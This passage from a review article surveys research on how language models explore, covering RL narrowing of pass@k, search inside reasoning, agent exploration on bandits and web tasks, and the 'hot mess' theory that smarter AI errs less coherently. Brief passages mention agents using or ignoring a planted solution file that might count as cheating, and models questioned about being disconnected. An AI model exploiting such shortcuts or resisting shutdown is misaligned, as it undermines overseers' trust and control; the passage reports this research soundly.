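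Lower entropy was only part of the cause. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, did expand the range of problems a model could solve. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts tested.

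*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) reports contrary evidence. It compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its extended reasoning on and off, giving both sides of each comparison the same total number of tokens. The reasoning models had about the same pass@k as the others on MATH-500, an older benchmark, but they led on the 2024 AIME and by more on the 2025 AIME. They also led on puzzles of medium difficulty. However, the Claude comparison is between two ways of running one model, so it measures the benefit of longer reasoning and not the effect of training.

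Longer training might also change the result. Yue and colleagues leave open whether it would eventually take a model past its base model, and suggest continued scaling and practice in interactive environments as possible improvements. Cui and colleagues agree that there is a ceiling if entropy runs out, but they blame the loss of entropy rather than reinforcement learning itself. Some methods seem to avoid the trade-off at small k. Wu and colleagues' remedy, for example, raised pass@1 and left pass@16 about the same. But when Jin and colleagues trained harder on the same responses by increasing the number of updates per batch, rewards on the training problems rose and average pass@64 on test problems fell.

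Researchers still disagreed in 2026 about whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model can do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it can if training follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems. A month later, Verma titled a chapter "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". The narrowing is well documented for the standard methods of 2025, but this doesn't show that every form of reinforcement learning must cause it.

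The trained model is usually the better choice for a user who makes only one attempt. Its narrower range of solutions matters more to someone who wants to run many attempts and check them automatically, or to continue the training, because both uses depend on the model sometimes producing less likely solutions.

### Search within a single answer

So far, exploration has meant differences between separate responses. But a reasoning model can also explore within one response, by starting an approach, checking it, backing up and trying another. This is internal search, so a wrong turn only wastes tokens.

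The two kinds of exploration overlap at certain words. *Reasoning with Exploration* (June 2025) found that words that steer an argument, such as "first", "because" and "however", have higher entropy than others. Models also tended to check their work or correct a mistake at points where entropy was high. If training removes the randomness at these points, it could remove some of the branching too.

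More branching isn't always better. *SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, October 2025) studied underthinking, in which a model drops promising ideas before working them out. One response from DeepSeek-R1 contained 74 separate thoughts of about 150 tokens each. Underthinking appeared in all six models tested, including QwQ-32B and several small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and was more frequent on harder problems and in wrong answers.

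This last finding is hard to interpret because their measure is the number of thoughts shorter than a chosen length, and longer responses have room for more of them. Wrong answers tend to be longer. On the 2024 AIME, the smallest model averaged about 6,400 tokens on the problems it got right but about 15,000 over all problems. Wrong answers could therefore contain more short thoughts even if the model switched between thoughts at the same rate in right and wrong answers.

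Their intervention gives better evidence. When a model wrote a word such as "Alternatively", a second model rated the idea the first was leaving. If the rating was high, the program went back and inserted a prompt to keep working on that idea. This raised the smallest model's score on the 2024 AIME from 28.9 to 40.0 percent, and QwQ-32B's score on the 2025 AIME from 63.3 to 73.3 percent, usually with shorter responses. Some of the gain may have come from the second model's judgment about which ideas were good, but the models being tested had evidently been abandoning useful ideas.

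A model can also keep exploring for too long. Shojaee and colleagues used puzzles because a simulator can check every candidate solution in a model's reasoning. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks it takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 and eight need 255.

"The Illusion of Thinking" examined how Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned through puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi with one to four disks, the model often found a correct solution early and then explored incorrect ones. With five to seven disks, its candidate solutions tended to improve as it reasoned. With eight or more, it almost never found a correct solution. Across the puzzles, when the model failed, it had often stuck with an early mistake. In tests of five reasoning models, responses grew longer as the puzzles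 got harder, but became shorter again near the point where accuracy collapsed, although the models had plenty of tokens left.

Continuing after a correct solution may be sensible, since the model has no simulator to tell it that the solution is right. Checking alternatives helps only if the model can recognize the best one, however, and it may misjudge them because it can't measure its candidates exactly, as an annealing program can measure its tours.

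Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (July 2025), in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, tested that judgment on problems from the 2024 AIME. They used DeepScaleR, with 1.5 billion parameters, and versions of Qwen and LLaMA distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 70 billion. At successive points in a model's reasoning, they inserted a complete correct solution as if the model had written it. The models often wrote thousands more tokens, questioned the solution and sometimes ended with a wrong answer. The researchers saw only two cases in which a model consistently accepted the solution from some point on. The test may exaggerate the problem, because the inserted text usually began with "Alternatively," which presents the solution as one more option. But it shows that finding a good answer and settling on it are separate abilities.

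The models in these trace studies date from 2025 or earlier, and current models are far stronger, so the eight-disk result doesn't show where the limit is now. Later models are also harder to study when their developers don't release the full reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues left OpenAI's o-series out of their trace analysis for this reason.

### Search without words

A model can also search without writing out its reasoning. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (February 2026), Cui and Ye studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that repeatedly passes its internal state through the same layers before it answers. Researchers can calculate the answer it would give if it stopped after any step. Cui and Ye gave it 260 multiple-choice questions, allowed 30 steps for each, and repeated every question with the options in 25 different orders.

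The model usually began with its probabilities spread across the four options and then came to favor one. In 32 percent of cases it backtracked, favoring one answer for at least three steps and later changing to another. In 72 percent of these reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. For example, when asked what starfish are, the model first favored "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm". It ended on the correct answer in 52 percent of reversals, and accuracy was 34 percent higher with backtracking than without. Backtracking may not have caused this difference, since the two groups may have contained different questions.

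The model settled on an answer sooner when Cui and Ye made the questions easier by replacing the plausible wrong options with obviously unrelated ones. They write in the abstract that this shortened exploration by 54 percent, but in the detailed results the harder version took 54 percent more steps than the easier one, which means exploration was about 35 percent shorter. When no option was correct, the probabilities stayed spread out for all 30 steps.

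It is debatable how much of this is exploration. Evenly spread probabilities at the start may just mean the model hasn't yet processed the question. The backtracking is stronger evidence of search, because the model first favors a specific wrong answer and then gives it up. The experiment covers one small model, so it isn't evidence about whether larger models search more. But it shows that, as in annealing, the amount of search can depend on the problem as well as on the searcher.

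### Variety between answers and search within them

Training may therefore make a model's responses more alike while increasing the search within each one. Suppose a model responds to the same problem ten times. Before training, each response tries one approach, and four different approaches appear across the ten. After training, every response tries the same three approaches in the same order and keeps the one that works. Each response now contains three times as much search, yet anyone who has seen one can predict the rest. This would be a clear counterexample to premise 2, the claim that exploring more makes an agent less predictable.

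Wu and colleagues' data give some support to this picture. They counted words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which often mark reconsideration. Early in training, these words became more common as accuracy rose, with or without Clip-Higher. But they later fell back toward their original frequency while accuracy leveled off. Word counts are also a rough measure, because a model can write "wait" without changing its approach.

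Policy entropy can't settle the question, because it is an average per token. The entropy of a whole response is roughly that average multiplied by the number of tokens. A model that averages 0.25 nats per token over 1,000 tokens has a total of 250 nats, while one that averages 0.05 over 8,000 tokens has 400. The second model's responses could vary more overall, even though each token is easier to predict. But most of that variation might be in wording, with the same approach and final answer every time.

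Jin and colleagues found that responses became less diverse as entropy fell, but they didn't count the approaches within each response. A proper test would sample many responses to the same problems before and after training. It would count the distinct approaches within each response and across all responses, and separately record how often the final answers agree.

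## How much language-model agents explore when they act

A reasoning model can abandon ten bad ideas within one answer and use only tokens, but an agent that acts needs clicks, measurements or money to try something, and it usually has a limited number of tries. Experiments since 2025 give mixed support to premise 1, which implies that stronger language models would use more of those tries to explore. Many models explore too little, and training them on tasks can make them explore even less. The strongest models tend to explore better, but often in fewer steps.

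### Reasoning and directed exploration

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, gave language models two bandit games that psychologists had already given to people. In one, 45 people had played 20 short games of ten rounds, with two arms whose average payoffs stayed fixed. In the other, 31 people had played 300 rounds with four arms whose payoffs drifted. The models received a written record of their earlier choices and rewards. The researchers then fitted everyone's choices to the same formula, in which the probability of choosing an arm is proportional to

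exp(β · (Q + φ·S + ρ·R)).

Q is the arm's estimated value, S is the uncertainty of that estimate, and R is 1 if the player chose the same arm last time and 0 otherwise. A low β means a lot of random exploration. ρ measures the player's tendency to repeat its last choice. A positive φ means directed exploration, while a negative φ means the player avoids arms it knows little about.

Suppose one arm has an estimated value of 60 with an uncertainty of 2, and another has an estimated value of 58 with an uncertainty of 6. With β = 0.2 and no habit, a player picks the less certain arm 60 percent of the time if φ is 1, 40 percent if φ is 0, and 23 percent if φ is −1.

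In the two-armed game, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 chose more randomly than people when they answered directly, and did less directed exploration, meaning they favored uncertain arms less. Prompting them to write out their reasoning first increased their directed exploration and made their choices less random. Giving o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash more built-in reasoning generally had the same effect. At its higher reasoning setting, o3-mini chose less randomly than people and did more directed exploration. More computation thus increased directed exploration, as premise 1 predicts, but reduced random exploration, which is the kind that makes an agent hard to predict.

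The four-armed game was harder for the models, because drifting payoffs require a player to keep checking neglected arms. Reasoning raised φ for most models, but not enough to produce effective directed exploration. φ stayed below zero for Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, so they still tended to avoid the arms they knew least about. People had the lowest regret, although some models came close with reasoning.

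### Greedy choices and early commitment

Model size has a similar effect, up to a point. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on bandits with ten arms and 50 rounds. When the models reasoned in writing, the 2-billion-parameter model tried four arms on average, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried 6.5. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 2.5. They rarely tried a new arm after the tenth round.

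Models can repeat an action because they are copying their history or because it has worked best. Schmied and colleagues gave models invented histories that ended with one action repeated up to 100 times. With the most repetitions, the smallest model chose the most frequent action 96 percent of the time, even if its results were poor, so it was copying its history. The largest model did this only 14 percent of the time and usually took the greedy action, the one with the best results so far. Knowing the right method didn't always stop models from acting greedily. Their written reasoning was correct in 87 percent of cases, but even then they chose the greedy action 64 percent of the time.

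Early commitment also appears in newer models. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had an agent delegate 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two other agents. One answered correctly 60 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, the same odds as in the earlier bandit example. Across 30 runs each, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to choose the same agent almost every time, and in some runs they chose the less accurate one.

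Some of these mistakes are unavoidable, since even a model that sent 25 questions to each agent would find the worse one ahead in about one run in five. Relying on the worse agent for all 50 questions also loses only five correct answers on average. The models settled on one agent within the first few rounds, when they had almost no evidence, and this is a clearer sign that they explored too little. An observer could not have known beforehand which agent a model would settle on, but could soon predict the rest of the run.

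Reinforcement learning can improve a language model's average results without making it explore enough. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 50-round bandit games. Some learned from rewards, and others from worked examples of the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule. The trained models' average regret was comparable to that of UCB and Thompson sampling, even in games six times as long. Yet they stopped exploring too soon and were more likely than the untrained models to fail early and not recover. Models rewarded for making the same choice as UCB learned a greedier version of the rule, which often did better than UCB on average.

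Schmied and colleagues found that reinforcement learning increased exploration in Gemma 2. The two results are compatible, because an agent can try more arms and still give up on the best one after a few unlucky results. The short training games may also have encouraged greedy choices, since wrongly dropping the best arm loses less reward in a short game than in a long one.

### Search tasks with traps

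Most real tasks don't offer a short list of options. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) introduces three search tasks in which an easy early success can distract an agent from something better. In the first, the agent looks for the highest point of a hidden curve with seven low hills and one tall, narrow peak. In the second, it explores a tree where some branches start with high rewards but hardly improve, while others start low and end high.

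The third task has 15 true-or-false variables and 120 hidden conditions, and the agent learns only how many conditions each setting satisfies. Eighty of the conditions are copies of one condition, which requires four particular variables to be set correctly. A random setting satisfies it one time in 16, so 24 random tries have a 79 percent chance of finding it. Changing one variable at a time usually doesn't reveal it, because the 80 copies add nothing to the score until all four variables are right.

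The table shows average scores with 48 queries, as a share of the best possible score. Each simple program is a few lines of code. For example, the one for the third task tries 24 random settings and then varies the best one it has found.

| Agent | Hidden curve | Tree | Hidden conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
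| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Simple program | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

The larger models did much better than the small ones on two tasks but worse on the tree task. GPT-5 used its lowest reasoning setting in these tests, so its scores don't show how well it can explore when it reasons at length. More reasoning had mixed effects on the smaller versions. On the hidden curve, it raised GPT-5 nano's score from 0.31 to 0.48 but lowered GPT-5 mini's from 0.77 to 0.58.

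Splitting the same 48 queries among separate runs usually helped. Keeping the best result from four runs of 12 queries raised GPT-5's score on the tree from 0.63 to 0.94. An agent that gains little from its later queries does better to start again without the early guess that was holding it back. For example, if an agent succeeds 20 percent of the time with 48 queries and 15 percent with 24, then at least one of two 24-query runs will succeed 28 percent of the time. An ideal agent would gain nothing from splitting, since it could make all the same queries in one run.

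### Finding a solution and ignoring it

Exploration helps only if the agent uses what it finds. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions where agents were working. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the solution was in a file called solution.sh in the agent's folder. They tested gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A they had trained on similar tasks. The agents came across the file in 79 to 81 percent of runs and opened or used it in 37 to 50 percent.

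Both figures are shares of all runs. In the runs where gpt-oss-120b found the file, it used it 46 percent of the time. It used what it found much less often in AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks such as managing email. In 97.5 percent of runs, it read help text saying that a command would return the complete solution, but it used the command in only 0.5 percent.

An agent could reasonably leave such a file alone, since it might be a trap or using it might count as cheating. To check whether agents had suspected a trap, Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 read the reasoning from runs in which it or gpt-oss-120b had ignored a solution. GLM-4.7 found no case where the agent had avoided the solution for that reason, and the reasoning typically didn't mention the solution. Models don't always write down their reasons, so this doesn't fully rule out deliberate avoidance. But agents used the solution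 much more when the researchers put it in the instructions.

More reasoning also helped here. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used 18 percent of the solutions it discovered at low reasoning effort, 37 percent at medium and 46 percent at high. On a set of real software faults, giving agents a file editor as an extra tool raised their success rate but made them less likely to use a solution they had found. More available actions give an agent more to explore in theory, but a convenient tool may lead it straight into a familiar routine.

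### How task training narrows exploration

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured exploration separately from success. They put agents in three text-based worlds, one each about household chores, science experiments and crafting objects. They gave the agents no task and told them to learn as much as possible in up to 100 steps. The researchers had listed the important places, objects and uses of objects in each world, and measured coverage as the share of this list that an agent discovered.

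They then trained two of the models with reinforcement learning that rewarded only completed tasks. Both became much better at their tasks but explored less. Qwen3-4B's average success rate rose from 23.4 to 73.9 percent, while its average coverage fell from 28.5 to 18.8 percent. Qwen2.5-7B's coverage fell from 22.2 to 12.6 percent, and it typically stopped exploring after about nine steps, compared with about 50 before training.

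The table shows results from two of the worlds.

| Agent | Household steps | Household coverage | Science steps | Science coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 19 | 36% | 88 | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B after task training | 36 | 33% | 43 | 13% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 23 | 37% | 98 | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25 | 52% | 51 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62 | 97% | 98 | 89% |

The number of steps an agent takes is a poor indicator of how well it explores. In the science world, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 4.5 both took about 98 steps, but Claude discovered more than twice as much. After training, Qwen3-4B took almost twice as many steps in the household world but discovered slightly less.

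The quality of exploration also affected later work. Each agent summarized what it had learned, and an untrained Qwen3-4B agent then used the summary to attempt tasks in the same world. Claude's summaries raised the Qwen3-4B agent's average success rate by 8.6 percentage points and GPT-4.1's raised it by 2.0, while Qwen3-4B's own summaries lowered it by 2.2. Brief or repetitive exploration can leave an agent with misleading notes.

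Training doesn't inevitably narrow a model's exploration, which depends partly on what developers reward. When Ye and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-4B for coverage instead of task success in one of every six attempts, its success rate reached 77.2 percent, or 79.5 percent if it explored before starting the task. In failed attempts, the model trained only on task success repeated earlier actions 63 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for the model trained on both.

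### New candidates or repeat measurements

Agents can explore too much or too little. In *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026), agents looked for the best of 160,000 possible proteins, each represented by four letters. Only 7 percent of the candidates were usable. An agent had 60 measurements, each with a typical error of about 7 percent. It could use a measurement to test a new candidate or retest an old one, and only the true value of its final choice counted.

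An agent can use a measurement to test a new candidate or to retest an old one. New candidates give it a chance of finding something better, while repeat tests help it avoid choosing a mediocre candidate that had one lucky reading. Both provide information, so an agent advised to "explore more" could do either. Karim and Keon compared five models with simple programs on an artificial set of values and on real data for two proteins, one of them GB1. The best possible choice scored 8.76 on each.

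| Agent | Repeat tests, artificial data | Final choice | Repeat tests, GB1 | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple guessing program | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 tested too few candidates. On GB1, DeepSeek tried an average of only 2.4 different candidates in 60 measurements. Giving the models a running summary of their results made little difference, but giving them a list of ten promising untried candidates led them to test more. The list also improved the final choices of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek on GB1 by more than three points. The models had apparently been repeating tests because they failed to generate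 other promising candidates.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem. It explored the artificial data about as widely as the guessing program, but in 78 percent of those runs it had measured its final choice only once. Too little reasoning doesn't seem to explain this, since it sometimes wrote more than 16,000 tokens before a single round of measurements. Karim and Keon replayed its runs, using the last round to retest its leading candidates. This recovered only about a quarter of what it had lost by choosing the wrong candidate, because dozens of its candidates had just one reading.

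The best balance depends on the problem. Repeat tests helped on the artificial data, where the best candidates had nearly equal values, but not on GB1, where the values were far enough apart for one reading to distinguish them. GPT-6.1 Sol cut its repeat tests from 44 percent on the artificial data to 19 percent on GB1, where it was the only model to do better than the guessing program, though by an uncertain margin. A good explorer adjusts in this way, so a stronger agent should explore more on some problems and less on others.

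### Better exploration in fewer steps

In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, the clearest comparison of stronger and weaker agents, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) built ten artificial websites and 1,800 tasks. Many tasks included distractors, such as products that matched the right one in search results but differed in a detail shown only on the product's own page. The researchers counted exploration as successful if the last item page an agent opened before its final action was the right one.

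As the number of distractors rose from one to three, OpenAI's computer-use agent running on GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept about 90 percent of their exploration success. The other four agents tested, Qwen3.5-122B, Fara-7B, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, lost between 26 and 49 percent of theirs.

The stronger agents did this without taking more steps. Claude's agent saw 96 percent of the relevant facts with an average of 14 clicks and other interface actions per task, while UI-TARS saw 80 percent with 35. Stronger agents can still explore too long. When OpenAI's agent went past the point where a successful run would have finished, it mostly kept opening item pages and searching.

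Newer models may have extended this lead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that the model beat the human baseline for action efficiency on 96 percent of levels in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. He also says that it explores unfamiliar environments better than earlier models did. Here too, the more capable model got more from each action. The older results on GPT-5 and small open models therefore don't show how well the best current agents explore.

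### Whether wider sampling is curiosity

One remedy for agents that settle too early is to generate more varied attempts. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) argues that this doesn't make an agent curious. In the paper's account, a curious agent predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions from what it observes, and chooses actions that it expects to improve them further. It also keeps what it has learned after the observations have left its context window, the text a model can read at once. In open-ended work, it must also choose its own questions. The paper concludes that current language-model agents explore only "stochastically", by drawing different samples from a model that stays the same.

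Some of the experiments support the distinction between sampling and curiosity. JafariRaviz and colleagues improved results by splitting a budget into separate runs, even though no run used information from the others. Wider sampling can therefore improve answers without curiosity. The agents that ignored planted solutions also failed to follow up an observation that should have changed their plans.

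But Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning made models choose less randomly and seek out uncertain options more in the two-armed bandit game, so "stochastically" describes their behavior poorly. That behavior comes close to passing a test that Amayuelas and colleagues themselves propose, in which a curious agent should prefer the more informative of two actions that are about equally useful for its task. The test also requires the preference to disappear when researchers remove the signal that supposedly causes it, which Zhang and colleagues did not try.

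The argument from an unchanging model is also weaker than it first appears. A UCB program follows a fixed rule too, and only its record of results changes, yet it still chooses actions for the information they can provide. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that a language model can similarly improve its predictions as its context grows. They still object that this doesn't by itself lead the model to seek informative actions, and that the improvement is lost when the context is cleared.

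Written notes can partly solve the second problem. Claude Opus 4.5's summaries, for example, helped another agent succeed. However, the researchers had told Claude to explore and arranged for it to write the summaries. The experiment therefore shows that a strong model can explore well when asked, but not that it would explore on its own when it has a task to finish.

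## Whether errors become less consistent as models reason longer and grow larger

Even if stronger agents explore more efficiently, their remaining mistakes could become more erratic. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (March 2023), Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then a research scientist at Google Brain, proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Many accounts of AI risk involve a superintelligent system that single-mindedly pursues a wrong goal. If he is right, a superintelligent system's failures would look more like industrial accidents, because they wouldn't serve any consistent goal.

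In 2026 experiments on language models, errors varied more between attempts the longer a model reasoned or acted. The evidence that larger models make less consistent errors is much weaker, and none of the experiments shows that exploration causes the inconsistency.

### A survey of animals, people, organizations and models

Sohl-Dickstein first tested his hypothesis by surveying 14 scientists he knew. Four of them listed machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions, which gave him 60 entities. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence (one of them had also written a list), and six others ranked them by coherence. He didn't tell them his hypothesis. He asked the coherence group how well each entity's behavior fitted the pursuit of a single fixed goal, and how far it avoided being a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

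Among living creatures, organizations and models alike, the smarter one group ranked an entity, the less coherent the other group tended to rank it. People largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein warned that they may have understood the question differently. He called the survey a pilot, based on the subjective judgments of a few people with similar backgrounds. He also suggested that smart creatures may seem incoherent only because people understand less of what they do. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but have more plans that humans fail to recognize. In that case, the survey would partly measure how well people understand a creature's behavior.

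Readers found further problems. One reply to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* pointed out that organizations can become well known by being clever or by being well coordinated. Those that are neither are rarely listed, so the two qualities can look opposed among the organizations that are, even if they are unrelated in general. The same reply argued that people confuse coherence with simplicity. An oak tree seems coherent because its behavior is easy to describe, but a thirsty oak in a box with a water lever would never pull it. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* adds that the trend might break down for more intelligent systems, as Sohl-Dickstein himself acknowledged. The survey was a reason to run better experiments, but it provides little evidence about how AI systems fail.

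### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these judgments with repeated tests of AI models. Sohl-Dickstein, by then at Anthropic, was one of the authors. They gave each model the same question many times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

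error-incoherence = variance / error

It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers are right on average and all of its error comes from variation between them.

For multiple-choice questions, one version of the calculation represents each answer as a list with a 1 for the option the model chose and a 0 for each of the others. The error is the squared distance between this list and the list for the correct answer. The table applies this to 30 invented sets of answers to a four-option question where A is correct.

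| Answers A / B / C / D | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 30 / 0 / 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 / 24 / 0 / 0 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 6 / 8 / 8 / 8 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| 27 / 3 / 0 / 0 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

In the two middle rows, both models are right six times, but one always makes the same mistake while the other's mistakes are spread over three options. The measure is meant to capture this difference. The bottom row shows how it can mislead. That model is right 90 percent of the time, by far the most reliable of the four, yet it has the highest error-incoherence. Whenever all the wrong answers are the same option, the ratio equals the share of right answers.

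Hägele and colleagues mostly used a version based on logarithms, but the squared version gave similar trends. In the summer of 2025, they tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on benchmarks including GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MMLU (questions from many school and university subjects). They collected at least 30 answers per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they usually sampled three answers with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, so some of the variance comes from changes in the prompt rather than chance.

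Hägele and colleagues also ran each of the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified 30 times, and asked models safety questions, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to one such question in almost every sample, but they chose this example because its variance was among the highest.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues grouped questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. Error-incoherence rose with length across all the tasks and frontier models they tested, whether they measured length in reasoning tokens or in actions. On GPQA, both bias and variance grew, but variance grew faster.

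Models often reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty, rather than length, might explain why their errors are less consistent. To check this, Hägele and colleagues divided the attempts at each question into those longer and those shorter than the median for that question. The two halves covered the same questions and had similar accuracy, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. The same was true on SWE-bench when they divided the runs by number of actions.

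This rules out the simplest explanation, that long attempts are inconsistent only because the questions are harder, but it doesn't show that extra reasoning causes the inconsistency. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long argument could support any of them. The pattern would then come from the questions. A model may also reason for longer in the attempts where it has already become confused.

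*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) gives some support to this last possibility, though it measured accuracy, not consistency. In ordinary samples from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the correlation between reasoning length and accuracy was −0.25. It almost disappeared among attempts that followed the same plan and differed only in how fully they wrote it out. For most models, longer reasoning was a sign that an attempt was going wrong, not the cause.

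Making more mistakes doesn't automatically raise a model's error-incoherence, which is the ratio of variance to error. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, called the main result trivial because models make more mistakes on complex tasks. But Hägele and colleagues scored software repairs by their unit tests. If a test passes in a share p of the runs, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. Making that test harder to pass would lower the ratio. The rise on SWE-bench therefore means that in longer runs, a larger share of failures came from tests that the model could sometimes pass, rather than tests that it always failed.

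Difficulty still affects how much results vary. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) ran GPT-5 variants three times on simulated physical tasks of four lengths. The average success rate fell from 93 percent on the shortest tasks to 41, 26 and 7 percent as the tasks got longer. The standard deviation between runs was 6 percentage points on the shortest tasks, rose to 17 and then 23, and fell back to 6 on the longest. Results vary little when an agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, so comparisons of variance have to account for the success rate.

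### Whether larger models make less consistent errors

The results on size are less clear. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on each group. Larger models were more accurate in every group, and their errors on the easier questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance as models grew, so error-incoherence stayed flat or rose. GPQA showed a similar pattern, but the trends were noisy, and reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than size did.

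The clearest increase in inconsistency with model size came from an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl by repeatedly stepping downhill. The models learned to predict each step as a string of digits. They then had to descend on their own from 4,096 starting points, taking 2,048 steps from each.

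Larger models came closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. Small models had lower error incoherence partly because they soon strayed from the correct path and stopped making progress, which kept their variance low.

This experiment gives little evidence about run-to-run consistency, because the models always chose their most probable digit. Starting twice from the same point would normally give the same path, so the variance comes from differences between starting points. The experiment does show that the effect doesn't require exploration, because error-incoherence rose as the runs grew longer even though the program the models imitated never takes a step in order to learn something.

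Only one of the "Hot Mess" paper's three settings measured real language models, and its results on size were mixed, so the data don't show that larger language models generally make less consistent errors. RobertM, a LessWrong writer, argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most experiments. He notes that the error-incoherence of Gemma 3, another family of models, fell with size on four of five groups of MMLU questions and rose slightly on the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the three settings show a robust link between intelligence and error-incoherence, but those two are the artificial task and the 2023 survey.

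Even a clear rise in error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, could result from an improvement. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.20, of which 0.08 is variance, and a larger model has an error of 0.05, of which 0.04 is variance. The larger model has less error and half the variance, but its error-incoherence is 0.8 rather than 0.4. The ratio doubles because bias² falls proportionally more than variance, from 0.12 to 0.01.

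*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) identifies a related problem with the logarithmic version. When a model names a single option each time, the ratio is roughly the number of answers that differ from its most common answer, divided by the number of wrong answers. If the most common answer is right, the two numbers are the same and the ratio is close to 1. A model that misses a question once in 30 attempts and one that misses it 14 times would therefore both score about 1.

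On a question a model usually gets wrong, its occasional right answers count as variance. Suppose a small model gives one wrong answer 27 times and the right answer three times, for a ratio of about 0.11. If a larger model gives the right answer 20 times and the same wrong answer ten times, its ratio is about 1. This could affect the Qwen3 results, where the models chose single options. It matters less for the main results on the frontier models, which gave a probability for every option.

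Studies that measure consistency directly can avoid this problem. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on reworded versions of the same questions. Larger models were more accurate and changed their answers less often. Written reasoning improved both accuracy and consistency, but models that used it still changed many of their answers. These results don't contradict Hägele and colleagues, because a model's answers can become more consistent overall while variance causes a larger share of its remaining errors.

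### Reasoning budgets and averaging

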